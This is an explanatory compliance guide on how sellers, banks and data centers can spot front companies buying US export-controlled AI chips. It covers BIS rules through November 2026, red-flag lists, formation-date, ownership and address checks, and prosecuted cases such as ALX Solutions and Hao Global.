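# Red flags of front companies buying export-controlled AI chips

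## What procurement fronts are and what the law expects of sellers

In the AI chip trade, a procurement front is a company that buys export-controlled hardware in its own name while hiding who will receive it. US law bars the sale of the most capable chips to certain buyers, most of them in China, unless the seller has a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. A front puts an acceptable name on the order, but sellers, banks, data-center operators and investigators can still check the company for warning signs, known in the trade as red flags. They can look at its age, premises, owners, order sizes and stated use for the chips, and at whether the chips turn up where it promised to install them.

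### The hardware and the reason for the controls

An AI accelerator is a chip built to train and run AI models. This work consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which an accelerator does in parallel on thousands of small arithmetic units, with very fast memory mounted next to them. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images for video games. Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 are well-known examples.

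Data centers usually buy accelerators in servers of eight, connected so closely that software can treat them almost as one processor. A server with eight H100s costs several hundred thousand dollars, weighs more than 100 kilograms and draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, roughly the average consumption of eight American homes. Companies that train large AI models run hundreds or thousands of these servers together. An honest buyer therefore needs money, a building, a large power supply and industrial cooling, and anyone vetting the buyer can check for all of these.

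BIS released its first controls on these chips, and on computers that contain them, on October 7, 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that revised the controls a year later. The stated reason is military. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists the uses that concern the agency: faster military planning and logistics in China, autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence, and the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. "Diversion" means sending goods to a user or country other than the one declared.

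The regulations rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The main control begins at a TPP of 4,800, and an H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

Some American accelerators can be sold to China legally. Under a January rule in the Federal Register (2026), BIS reviews license applications for chips of the H200's class case by case. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers for use in the United States. An independent laboratory must examine every shipment before it leaves the country, and the recipient must screen its own customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. A front is useful to buyers who want something better than an H200 or who could not meet these conditions.

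### What a front hides

Whether a sale needs a license depends mainly on the country the goods are going to, the country where the buyer or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) is headquartered, and how the goods will be used. A front company misstates at least one of these facts.

The simplest arrangement is a purchase inside the United States. A server maker in California that sells to a company in Texas is not exporting, so it needs no license. If someone else later ships the servers to China, that person commits the unlawful export, and the maker's paperwork shows an ordinary domestic sale.

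Other fronts operate in countries to which sellers could ship without a license. In October 2023 BIS extended the license requirement, with a presumption of denial, to Macau and all 22 countries under a US arms embargo, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The embargoed countries, which include China, make up Country Group D:5 in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of commercial and dual-use goods. BIS also applied the license requirement to groups D:1 and D:4, which hold countries of national-security and missile-technology concern. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil were outside all three groups. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses almost everywhere, but the Trump administration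 announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

That left a gap, though a narrower one than some sellers seem to have assumed. Under the 2023 rule, any buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau also needs a license, wherever in the world it takes delivery. BIS restated this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, and dated the requirement to November 17, 2023. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) also pointed out that the promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule never extended to companies with D:5 parents.

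Two companies in the same Kuala Lumpur office park could each have ordered fifty servers in 2024, with paperwork that differed only in the name of a shareholder. If one belonged to a Malaysian family and the other to a parent company in Shenzhen, the seller would have needed a license only for the Shenzhen-owned company's order.

### Fronts, shells, resellers and straw buyers

People use these four words loosely, and the differences matter because two of them describe perfectly lawful businesses.

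A front company buys goods in its own name and hides the real recipient. It may have staff, an office and some genuine customers. A shell company is a registered company with little or no staff, premises or trade. Many shells are lawful. For example, a developer may set one up to own a single data center, so that lenders have a claim on that building alone.

A reseller buys goods to sell them on, and resellers handle much of the server trade. A reseller becomes a front when it conceals or misstates who the next customer is. A straw buyer poses as the true purchaser while buying for someone else, usually with that person's money. A straw buyer can be a person or a company, and the term often describes a role in a single deal.

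One company can be all four. But a checker who looks only for shells will miss a front that has a warehouse and ten employees, and will needlessly question many honest holding companies. Checks on a buyer's age, premises and staff mostly measure how little substance the company has. Only checks on ownership, end use and installation bear directly on whether it is hiding a recipient.

### Knowledge, red flags and self-blinding

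Many duties in the EAR arise only when a seller has "knowledge" of some fact, a term the regulations define more broadly than ordinary speech does. Under the definition BIS quoted in a 2004 notice, knowledge of a fact includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Investigators may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of facts. In the same notice, BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard, which would have made it easier to hold merely careless sellers liable. Later commentary on Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, still quotes the old wording. It notes that the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials, uses identical concepts, and predicts that export regulators will follow the decades of "high probability" cases brought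 under that law.

BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, a section of the EAR that dates from 1996, gives sellers practical instructions. A seller who sees nothing abnormal may accept the customer's statements and repeat them in export documents, with no general duty to investigate.

A red flag is a fact about the deal that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Once the company becomes aware of one, the seller must inquire into the end use, the end user (the party that will actually run the chips) and the final destination, then reassess all the information in light of the answers. If the answers explain the suspicious fact, the sale may go ahead. If they do not, the seller can drop the sale or submit the matter to BIS, normally as a license application, and wait. A seller who ships anyway risks having the unexplained flag later count as knowledge of a violation. In practice, sellers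 use their judgment to resolve a flag after completing all the checks.

A seller can't avoid liability by choosing to stay ignorant. BIS tells sellers not to "self-blind", meaning not to cut off information that would normally reach them, for example by telling sales staff to ask customers not to discuss where the product is going. BIS usually treats such a policy as an aggravating factor when it sets a penalty. What one employee knows can also count as the knowledge of the whole firm. If a salesperson hears over lunch that the servers are bound for Shanghai and nobody tells the compliance office, the firm may still be treated as having known.

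The prohibition applies to anyone, not only exporters, who sells, finances, stores, transports or services goods knowing that a violation of the EAR involving the goods has occurred or is about to occur. A seller can therefore be liable even for a domestic sale, and banks and data-center operators have reason to make the same checks.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, sets the penalties. A person who willfully violates the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. Civil penalties generally require no proof of intent. The maximum civil penalty is either $300,000, raised each year for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. At these server prices, the second figure is nearly always greater, and on a $10 million order it is $20 million. BIS can also take away a company's right to export.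 BIS warns that even if nobody has broken the EAR, it may put a foreign party on the Entity List for training AI models that could support Chinese weapons or military-intelligence work. Parties on that list cannot receive US goods without a license.

### BIS's list of May 2025

Most of the current profile of a front comes from guidance that BIS published on May 13, 2025. It lists eleven red flags specific to advanced chips and seven due-diligence actions for sellers with new customers. BIS does not group the red flags, but they fit fairly naturally under four questions. The last column of the table gives the nearest match among the twelve general red flags that open Supplement No. 3. Numbers in parentheses are BIS's own.

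| Question | Red flags of May 2025 | Due-diligence actions of May 2025 | General entries in Supplement No. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the company real? | It received no advanced chips before October 2022 (1), or far more since then (2). It gives a home address and no other site (3). It has almost no online presence, or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language (4). The end user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company (8). | Check the date of incorporation (1). | Little or no business background (4) |
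| Who controls it? | The seller cannot establish where the headquarters or ultimate parent is (5). The address matches or resembles that of a party on a US restricted list (7). A cloud provider cannot affirm that its users have no Chinese headquarters (11). | Examine the ownership structure for a parent in D:5 or Macau (2). | None |
| Can it use the chips? | The named recipient is a bank, mail center, freight forwarder or similar business with no need for many accelerators (6). The data center cannot affirm that it has the power, cooling and space (10). | Compare the order with the customer's line of business (3). Get a written attestation from the data center (6). Look harder at sites above 10 megawatts (7). | Product does not fit the buyer's business (2) or the country's technical level (3); buyer does not know what the product can do (6); buyer declines installation, training or maintenance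 (7) |
| Where will the chips be? | Nobody will give the final delivery or installation address (5). The purchaser is in a country that requires a license (9). | Tell the customer about the license rules (4). Obtain a signed end-user certification (5). | Reluctance or evasion about end use (1, 12); vague delivery dates (8); freight forwarder as final destination (9); odd route (10) or packaging (11) |

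The older list already covers much of what people now describe as the profile of a chip front. It includes the mismatch between a small company and a huge order, which BIS illustrates with a bakery that wants several sophisticated lasers. It also includes buyers who turn down installation or grow vague when asked about the end use. The 2025 list has no counterpart to one older sign, a customer who offers cash for a very expensive item when the seller would expect to arrange financing.

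BIS's 2025 guidance mostly adds red flags about the customer's identity. The general list covers a company's age only with the phrase "little or no business background", while the guidance sets two tests based on a date, October 2022. The guidance also adds home addresses, virtual offices, thin websites and shared addresses. The largest addition is ownership, which none of the twelve general entries mentions. BIS had begun to address ownership a few months earlier, in its December 2024 rules. Those rules added eight red flags, by the count in Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*, and most of them concern chip factories. But the current Supplement No. 3 also has an entry (21) on orders whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain, which names advanced computing items, and another (24) on new customers whose senior managers overlap with those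 of a company on the Entity List.

Some of the 2025 red flags are narrower than they look in summary. A home address counts only when the order has more chips than one person could plausibly use, so a researcher who orders a single card does not trigger it. Others are very broad. Together, red flags 1 and 2 cover any customer that never bought advanced chips before October 2022 and any customer that has bought many more since, which includes almost every growing AI company. A data center with too little power raises a red flag, but one with more than 10 megawatts also calls for extra scrutiny. BIS's reason is the amount of computing such a site could offer to developers with Chinese parent companies.

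Several entries apply expressly to "domestic or foreign" customers. Before doing business with either, BIS wants sellers to send the notice of license rules and seek the end-user certification.

The guidance is advisory, so a seller does not break the law merely by skipping one of the seven actions. It matters legally because of how the law defines knowledge. Before May 2025, a seller might have argued that a virtual office or a missing parent company meant nothing to people who sell servers. BIS has since told the whole industry in writing what those facts can mean, and a prosecutor can show the document to a jury. BIS adds that a customer's refusal to attest to one of the requested facts may itself be a red flag, so asking can produce evidence even if the customer doesn't answer.

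### The rules since November 19, 2026

The gap for third countries has narrowed a good deal. An interim final rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026, with public comments open until January 19, 2027. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "AI" because an executive order changed the government's terminology. According to the BIS press release (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an export regulation.

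A BIS interim final rule now requires sellers to get a license to send advanced accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. It restores the earlier license requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The 2023 license requirement for buyers whose parent companies are based in D:5 countries still applies worldwide.

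Companies that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, are excluded from the five-country requirement if the exporter files certain reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping its Malaysian data centers without a license for each shipment. The exclusion makes ownership matter more, because a buyer in Malaysia now has to show that it has an American parent, whereas before it only had to show that it didn't have a Chinese one. Sales inside the United States still need no license. If the new requirement works as intended, some attempts to evade the controls will probably shift to buyers with American addresses, so checks on domestic customers deserve more care than many sellers have given them.

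The second large change concerns remote access to computing power. Since an advisory opinion of January 2009, BIS had held that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent time on accelerators in Malaysia that no one could lawfully sell to it. Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, a seller needs a license when it knows that the chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau. At about 15,800 TPP per H100, the threshold is about 760 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers. With the newer B200, rated at about 36,000 TPP, a little over 40 servers are enough.

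Operators cannot stay under the threshold by dividing work among several buildings because, according to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources and balance their workloads as a unit. The control also applies after delivery. An operator that bought chips for European customers needs a separate license if it later turns the same machines over to a Chinese developer above the threshold. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts for users of shopping sites and social media. Data centers that served such customers before publication have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or face export restrictions.

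Under the new control, a seller may be barred from sending chips to a genuine data center, with real owners and all its servers in place, because of who rents the chips. BIS now requires chip exporters, foreign chip foundries and data centers to investigate their customers thoroughly and to find out whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls them, even through other companies. The ownership check was only a recommendation in May 2025, but it is now part of complying with the law for transactions under the new control. How far the government will apply its rules to past conduct is in dispute. Morrison Foerster uses the word "contestable" for several statements in the rule about the legal status of data centers that had already given remote access to companies with Chinese parents.

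BIS amended Part 732 along with nine other parts of the EAR, so a seller should work from a copy of Supplement No. 3 dated after November 19. Red Flags 28 and 29, at the end of the January 2026 version, need particular care. BIS added Red Flag 28, on cloud providers that help foreign customers train AI models, through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule). This red flag depends on an export classification for model weights, the numbers that training produces, and the new rule abolishes that classification. Red Flag 29 would require a seller who knows that a foreign party has an owner on the Entity List to determine the size of that owner's stake or obtain any license the owner's listing requires. BIS suspended it in November 2025 and extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for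 Affiliates* (2026).

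## Checking when the company was formed and what it has bought before

It makes sense to begin with the company's formation date, which takes a few minutes to look up and costs little or nothing. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS used October 2022 as the reference date for this check and for the two red flags on purchase history, which are that the company bought no advanced chips before that date or has bought far more since.

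### Why October 2022

BIS does not explain its reasoning, but presumably a company set up purely to evade the controls will nearly always be younger than they are. Until the first controls came out on October 7, 2022, a Chinese company could generally order Nvidia's best chips openly and had little need of a front. There may be a few exceptions, because Nvidia disclosed at the end of August 2022 that the US government had begun to require licenses for its top chips, and a smuggler could have registered a company in September. The purchase flags extend the idea to older companies. If a firm traded in phone parts for ten years and first ordered accelerators in 2023, its age does not explain the order.

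OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, less than eight weeks after the controls, and set off a worldwide rush of legitimate demand for accelerators. Nvidia's H100 had only just begun to ship in October 2022, so almost nobody could have bought one before the cut-off. Earlier customers would mostly have bought the A100, which went on sale in 2020 and whose total processing performance of 4,992 barely exceeds the control's threshold. To avoid both purchase flags, a customer must have bought A100s or one of a few comparable chips in a window of a little over two years before the cut-off, and must not have bought many more since. Some universities meet both conditions, but many growing AI companies don't, so the flags catch them.

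BIS refers to "exports" that the customer received, but it applies the first purchase flag to domestic customers, who receive no exports when they buy from an American seller. A checker should therefore count purchases of every kind.

### Building a timeline

A formation date means little unless it is compared with other dates. The company registry can show when a company changed its name, its directors or, in many countries, its declared line of business. Registries vary a lot in how much they disclose. Companies House, the British registry, publishes the whole filing history for free, including annual accounts. Singapore's registry sells a profile of each company for a few dollars, with its former names and principal activities. Delaware, where many American companies register, confirms the formation date but publishes neither directors nor accounts. BIS also suggests asking new customers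 for a copy of their business license.

Accounts show whether the company did any business between its formation and its order. A British company that filed dormant accounts for six years and then ordered $10 million of servers counts as new for this check. Most private American companies don't publish accounts, so the seller has to ask for audited statements or, if those aren't available, tax returns and a letter from the bank.

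Trade records are incomplete. Commercial databases compile the manifests of ships arriving in the United States, but air-cargo manifests are confidential, and servers often travel by air. American companies' export declarations are also confidential, though a company can get its own from the government and share them. For accelerators, old invoices are usually better evidence. A customer that bought A100s in 2021 can produce the invoices and serial numbers, and the manufacturer can confirm them. The seller should also use its own records, including early inquiries and quotes that did not lead to a sale.

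The checker then compares the company's history with the dates when controls changed, the earliest being October 2022. The November 2023 revision added the rule on Chinese parent companies and, according to BIS, license requirements for more than 40 additional countries. Each revision closed a different route, so which event in a company's history looks suspicious depends on the revision.

| Date of change | Sales that began to need a license | Company event near that date that deserves a question |
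|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | Advanced chips to China | Formation, or a first order for accelerators |
| November 17, 2023 | Buyers anywhere with a parent in China or another D:5 country; more than 40 further countries | A Chinese shareholder leaves a company in Singapore or Malaysia |
| November 19, 2026 | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for US-headquartered companies | A company in one of the five acquires an American parent, or an American affiliate starts buying for it |

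A match between the two columns of dates is only a reason to ask questions. A Singapore firm may have bought out its Chinese shareholder in November 2023 to comply with the new rule, which would look the same on a timeline as a sham transfer. Only the ownership checks can distinguish the two.

### ALX Solutions

ALX Solutions, of El Monte, California, is the clearest case of a company that appeared along with the controls. According to the criminal complaint that federal prosecutors filed in August 2025, it was formed in 2022, shortly after the license requirement began. The complaint names two people who ran it, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28-year-old Chinese nationals. The BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China*, which draws on the court documents, lists three known staff: Geng, who handled the finances; Yang, the secretary; and a chief executive whom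 the documents do not name.

ALX was buying on a large scale before it was a year old. Freifeld reported for Reuters that from at least August 2023 to July 2024, it bought more than 200 H100s from Super Micro Computer, a server maker in San Jose, and declared that the end users were in Singapore and Japan. One 2023 invoice was for more than $28.4 million, far more than 200 H100s would have cost, so it presumably covered other hardware too.

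ALX had declared a customer in Singapore for the goods on that invoice. A US export control officer stationed there could not verify that the chips had arrived in the country. The customer did not exist at the address ALX had given. The investigators therefore concluded that ALX had apparently shipped the chips to someone else.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, export records show that ALX sent a shipment in December 2024 and at least 20 earlier ones to shipping companies and freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. Freight forwarders arrange transport for other people's goods and have no use for H100s themselves. None of these companies paid ALX. It received payments from companies in Hong Kong and China instead, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024. US customs officers checked the December shipment,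 which included H100s and GeForce RTX 4090 graphics cards. Prosecutors allege that its label falsely described the contents and that ALX never applied for a license. When agents searched ALX's office in the summer of 2025, they seized phones with messages about sending controlled chips to China through Malaysia.

Any one checker could see very little of this. Super Micro could have looked up the formation date and asked ALX what it had bought before. It also had the name and address of the Singapore customer, and checking those would have been more productive. ALX's bank could see who was paying, and the carriers could see where the boxes went. In fairness to Super Micro, BIS did not publish its advice about October 2022 until almost two years after the first of these purchases, though the older red flag for customers with little or no business background already applied. Super Micro told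 the BBC that it was committed to complying with export rules.

Prosecutors charged Geng and Yang under the Export Control Reform Act. In January 2026, a Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty in federal court in Los Angeles to conspiring to export AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars" (Clough 2026, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*, Law360). On June 12, a California federal court sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for the same kind of conspiracy (Clough 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The defendant in both reports is probably Geng or Yang, because the federal district, charge and sums match the ALX case. The complaint's claims about the other should still be read as allegations.

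### Old companies with new business

A seller who only checked that a company was formed before the export controls would have rejected ALX but accepted Hao Global, of Sugar Land, Texas. Alan Hao Hsu founded Hao Global in November 2014. It was then inactive for almost ten years, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*, until Hsu began buying accelerators in October 2024. By May 2025, Hsu and the company had bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth. A federal prosecutor called Hao Global a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources", KEDT (2025) reported.

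Hao Global's purchase history would have raised suspicion even though its registration date did not. Its first transaction was a $10.8 million purchase of 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that each hold up to eight GPUs. The Wire China identifies the seller as Lenovo and, citing Hsu's plea agreement, reports that Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team the chips were for an end user in the United States. The real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, and the court scheduled sentencing for February 18, 2026.

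Hsu used a dormant company of his own, but anyone can buy one. Agents in many countries register "shelf companies", leave them idle and sell them to customers who want an older founding date. This is lawful, and some buyers only want to save time or qualify for contracts that require several years in business. The sale is often visible in the company registry, because the directors all change on one day and a new name or line of business follows within weeks. When a checker finds this pattern, the company's relevant age starts from the day the directors changed.

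BIS recommends its due-diligence actions especially for customers outside Country Group A:1, a list of mostly US allies. ALX and Hao Global were both US companies, so a seller who checked formation dates only for overseas customers would have missed both.

### Genuine neoclouds with the same dates

Neoclouds, young companies that rent out AI accelerators, look very suspicious by these tests because most of them either did not exist in October 2022 or were in a different business.

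| Company | Origin | Scale | Date signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave (US) | 2017, as the cryptocurrency miner Atlantic Crypto; new name in 2019 | More than 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centers at the end of 2024 | Sharp rise in purchases; change of name and business |
| Voltage Park (US) | 2023 | About 24,000 H100s, for which it paid some $500 million | Formation after the cut-off; no earlier purchases |
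| Nscale (UK) | 2024, out of the cryptocurrency miner Arkon Energy | $1.1 billion funding round in September 2025; a contract to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 GPUs | Formation after the cut-off; no earlier purchases |
| Nebius (Netherlands) | 2007, as the parent of the Russian search company Yandex; new name and business in 2024 | $17.4 billion contract with Microsoft in September 2025 | Sharp rise in purchases; change of name, business and ownership |

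CoreWeave's revenue rose roughly 120-fold in two years, from about $16 million in 2022 to $1.9 billion in 2024, nearly all of it from renting out accelerators. ALX grew much less. Voltage Park announced its half-billion-dollar purchase in the year it was founded. Nebius may be the most instructive of the four. In the summer of 2024 it sold its Russian operations, changed its name and turned to AI computing. A checker who knew only the registry entries would see an old company with a past in an arms-embargoed country, a sudden change of owners and a very large demand for chips. But Nebius was also listed on Nasdaq, and its public filings disclosed all of this.

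Nobody has published a count of how many honest buyers trigger the date-based red flags. Judging by the industry's history, most of those that have entered the market since 2022 probably do.

### What an honest start-up can show

When a young company buys tens of millions of dollars of hardware, the source of its money is often the quickest way to tell whether it is a start-up or a front. Neoclouds typically raise money before they order, from identifiable investors and lenders who have usually examined the business because they lose their money if it fails. Hao Global's money, by contrast, came from two Chinese companies through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan. A seller can ask for audited accounts or a bank's confirmation of funds, and can then ask why any third party is paying.

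Power contracts are useful because a utility or data-center landlord has to sign them, often a year or more before the servers arrive. Whether the power is enough for the order is a separate calculation. A neocloud that has ordered 500 servers has also normally lined up someone to rent them, since idle accelerators lose value quickly. Even under a confidentiality agreement, it can usually arrange for the customer to speak to the seller privately.

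The seller should get these facts from the outsiders themselves, using contact details it has found independently, because a customer asked for evidence that it is a real business may supply whatever it thinks will satisfy the seller. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, which describes a pending prosecution, quotes a June 2023 message in which one defendant allegedly told the others that a supplier needed "more details about your company, customers, revenue". Prosecutors say the three discussed "fake" corporate niceties to help the purchase along. These allegations are unproven, and both orders that prosecutors describe, from October 2023 and April 2024, fell through.

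Some honest companies will also do badly on these checks. A company funded entirely by its founder has no investors to name, and a start-up that hasn't announced itself may have no public customers. But such companies tend to place small orders, and one that wants $28 million of servers should be able to convince someone other than the seller that it is real.

### The cut-off date loses value

As time passes, the October 2022 cut-off flags a growing share of honest companies. A customer formed in 2024 will always trigger the flag for having bought nothing before that date, even after ten years of legitimate trade. The practical approach is to resolve the flag once, record the reasons and look again only if the customer's ownership or buying pattern changes.

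A hypothetical example shows how weak the flag can become. Suppose that one new customer in 100 is a front, and that 95 percent of fronts and 60 percent of honest customers bought no advanced chips before October 2022. A customer with the flag then has about a 1.6 percent chance of being a front, up from 1 percent. Once 85 percent of honest customers also have the flag, it raises the chance only to about 1.1 percent. Fronts can also adapt, because BIS has published the date and an older company is easy to buy.

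Intervals are more reliable than a fixed date. A checker can measure the time from formation, or from the end of a dormant period, to the first large order, and can compare that order with the company's largest previous one. ALX began buying in bulk less than a year after it was formed. Hao Global went from no orders to a $10.8 million order in the month it became active again. Voltage Park would look about as suspicious on both measures, so a seller would still have to ask who was paying for the chips and who would use them.

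## Checking addresses, premises, online presence and staff

A seller can look up a buyer's address almost as quickly as its formation date, and the address often reveals more. ALX's supposed customer in Singapore would have failed this check because it did not exist at the address on the paperwork. But most server buyers have several addresses, and some addresses that look suspicious are harmless.

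### Four kinds of address

| Address | What it shows | Who can confirm it | What an honest buyer may have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | Where courts and tax offices send letters | The company registry | The office of a law firm or filing agent |
| Office | Where staff work | The landlord | A coworking space, or nothing, because everyone works from home |
| Delivery | Where the carrier hands over the goods | The carrier or warehouse | A warehouse, or a firm that mounts servers in racks and tests them |
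| Installation | Where the chips will run | The data-center operator | An address that it will give only under a confidentiality agreement |

BIS advises sellers to ask for the customer's address, the delivery and installation addresses, and the name and address of the end user if that is someone else. A customer who plans to resell should also name the next buyer. Sellers can compare the answers with each other and with the phone number, since BIS treats a number from the wrong country as a warning sign.

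The installation address matters most because it is the only one of the four that shows where the chips are supposed to end up. A seller can ask the data center whether the buyer has a contract there, and can separately check whether the site has enough power and whether the servers ever arrive.

### The address red flags

A bulk order from a home address is the easiest of these flags to judge. A 200-amp electricity supply, common in newer American houses, delivers at most 48 kilowatts, so five eight-GPU servers would overload it even with everything else switched off. Many founders register a company at home, and they can clear the flag by naming the place where the servers will run.

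BIS also warns about end users whose address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company. A virtual office is a business address rented to companies that don't work there, usually with mail handling and sometimes a receptionist. A web search for the street and suite number often turns up the provider's price list. A virtual office address is weak evidence against a neocloud that receives its mail there and has its servers sent to a data center. It is much stronger evidence when the buyer names the virtual office as the place of use, because a rack of accelerators can't be run there.

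Honest exporters routinely use freight forwarders as intermediate consignees, meaning parties that handle goods on the way. The flag applies when a forwarder is the ultimate consignee, the party that is supposed to keep the goods. ALX's shipments went to forwarders and shipping companies of this sort. Banks are also on BIS's list. A bank that leases servers to a customer may properly appear as the purchaser, but it is unlikely to want them delivered to a branch.

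At least one real case involved a mail center, though it concerned Iran and not AI chips. In September 2025, BIS added Smart Mail Services to the Entity List. According to the research company Kharon, BIS said the firm facilitated the transshipment network of Hossein Hatefi Ardakani, whom the US Treasury had sanctioned in 2023.

The remaining flag is an address that matches or resembles that of a party on a US restricted list. The rule that introduced address-only listings (BIS, 2024) requires a seller to verify that a buyer with a shared address is not the listed party under another name and is not acting on its behalf. A separate lease, different officers and a trading record from before the listing would help to show this.

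### Addresses on the Entity List

Until 2024, BIS put companies on the Entity List only by name. The people behind a shell company could dissolve it, form another and carry on from the same mailbox. In June 2024, BIS began listing some addresses without a company name, so that the restrictions apply to every company that uses them. Four rules have added a total of 19 such addresses.

| Rule | Addresses added | BIS's grounds |
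|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 8 in Hong Kong | Significant transshipment to Russia; many companies there at risk of violations, some with links to restricted parties |
| August 2024 | 3 listed under China, 1 under Turkey | The same |
| November 2024 | 4 listed under China | The same |
| October 2025 | 3 in Hong Kong | Links to the procurement network of Emily Liu, whom the Treasury had sanctioned over support for an Iranian electronics company |

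The later additions appear in BIS's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2024), *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024) and *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). None of the stated grounds mentions AI chips, but the license requirement covers everything on the Commerce Control List, the government's catalog of controlled goods, which includes advanced accelerators.

A seller needs a license if any company using one of these addresses is the purchaser, the intermediate or ultimate consignee, or the end user. License exceptions, which let some exports go ahead without an application, are almost entirely unavailable. BIS asks the seller to name the company in the application and state that its address is on the list. BIS will probably refuse, since it reviews these applications under a presumption of denial. In 2024 it estimated that the new system would produce no additional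 license applications, which suggests it expected sellers to give up the sale.

The entries have little direct effect on accelerator sales, because sellers already need a license to ship accelerators to China, including Hong Kong. The entries are more useful when a Hong Kong address appears somewhere less obvious, such as the billing address on an order for a data center in another country.

BIS also wants to put pressure on the firms that supply these addresses. In *Department of Commerce Announces Additional Export Restrictions to Counter Russian Aggression*, it predicted that shell companies would find it harder to get addresses from corporate-services providers. The license requirement can also hurt honest tenants, because it does not exempt them.

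In its most prominent recent action on AI chips, BIS went back to listing companies by name. In November 2026 it added Singapore-based Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, citing a significant risk of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule does not state that any diversion occurred. Sharing an address with one of the seven is now a red flag that any new cloud company would need to explain.

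### A screening system that missed an address

Many companies built their screening software to compare names, so it can miss an entry like "Address 04", which lists only an address. Teledyne FLIR, an American maker of thermal cameras, made eight exports to a Hong Kong address that BIS had listed in 2024, according to JD Supra's *BIS Fines Thermal Camera Exporter $1 Million for China Export Violations*. The company had asked its screening vendor about address-only updates, but its system did not catch the address until an employee reported the problem in early 2025.

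Teledyne FLIR disclosed the exports voluntarily and settled with BIS for $1 million in February 2026. The settlement covered 19 alleged violations, according to *BIS Fines Teledyne FLIR $1 Million for Unlicensed China-Related Thermal Camera Exports* (2026). Most of them did not involve addresses, so the sum is a poor guide to what BIS would charge for a missed address alone. To avoid the same mistake, a seller can enter one of the 19 addresses under an invented company name and check whether its software flags the entry.

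### How to match addresses

The main tool is the Consolidated Screening List, which combines restricted-party lists from the Departments of Commerce, State and the Treasury. The International Trade Administration's *Consolidated Screening List* page offers a search engine, downloadable files and an API. The fuzzy search, which also finds near matches, is for names. The agency's *CSL Search* (2025) page also has an address field, but a buyer can write the same address in many ways, so a careful checker will download the files and compare the addresses directly.

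1. **Collect every address.** The order, invoices, shipping instructions, website and registry filings may each give a different one.
2. **Put them in a standard form.** Split each address into unit, floor, building, street number, street, city and country. Remove labels such as "Room", "Rm." and "Flat" but keep the number. Map coordinates help where a building has several names, and also in Hong Kong, which has no postal codes.
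3. **Compare the parts.** Look for the same unit, then the same building, then a similar street address. A buyer who leaves out the unit number in a large building has to supply it before the comparison means anything.
4. **Look for related companies.** Search registries and the web for others with the same suite, phone number, officers or filing agent, and screen those companies too.
5. **Confirm any match.** The International Trade Administration tells users to check the official lists and the Federal Register before they act.

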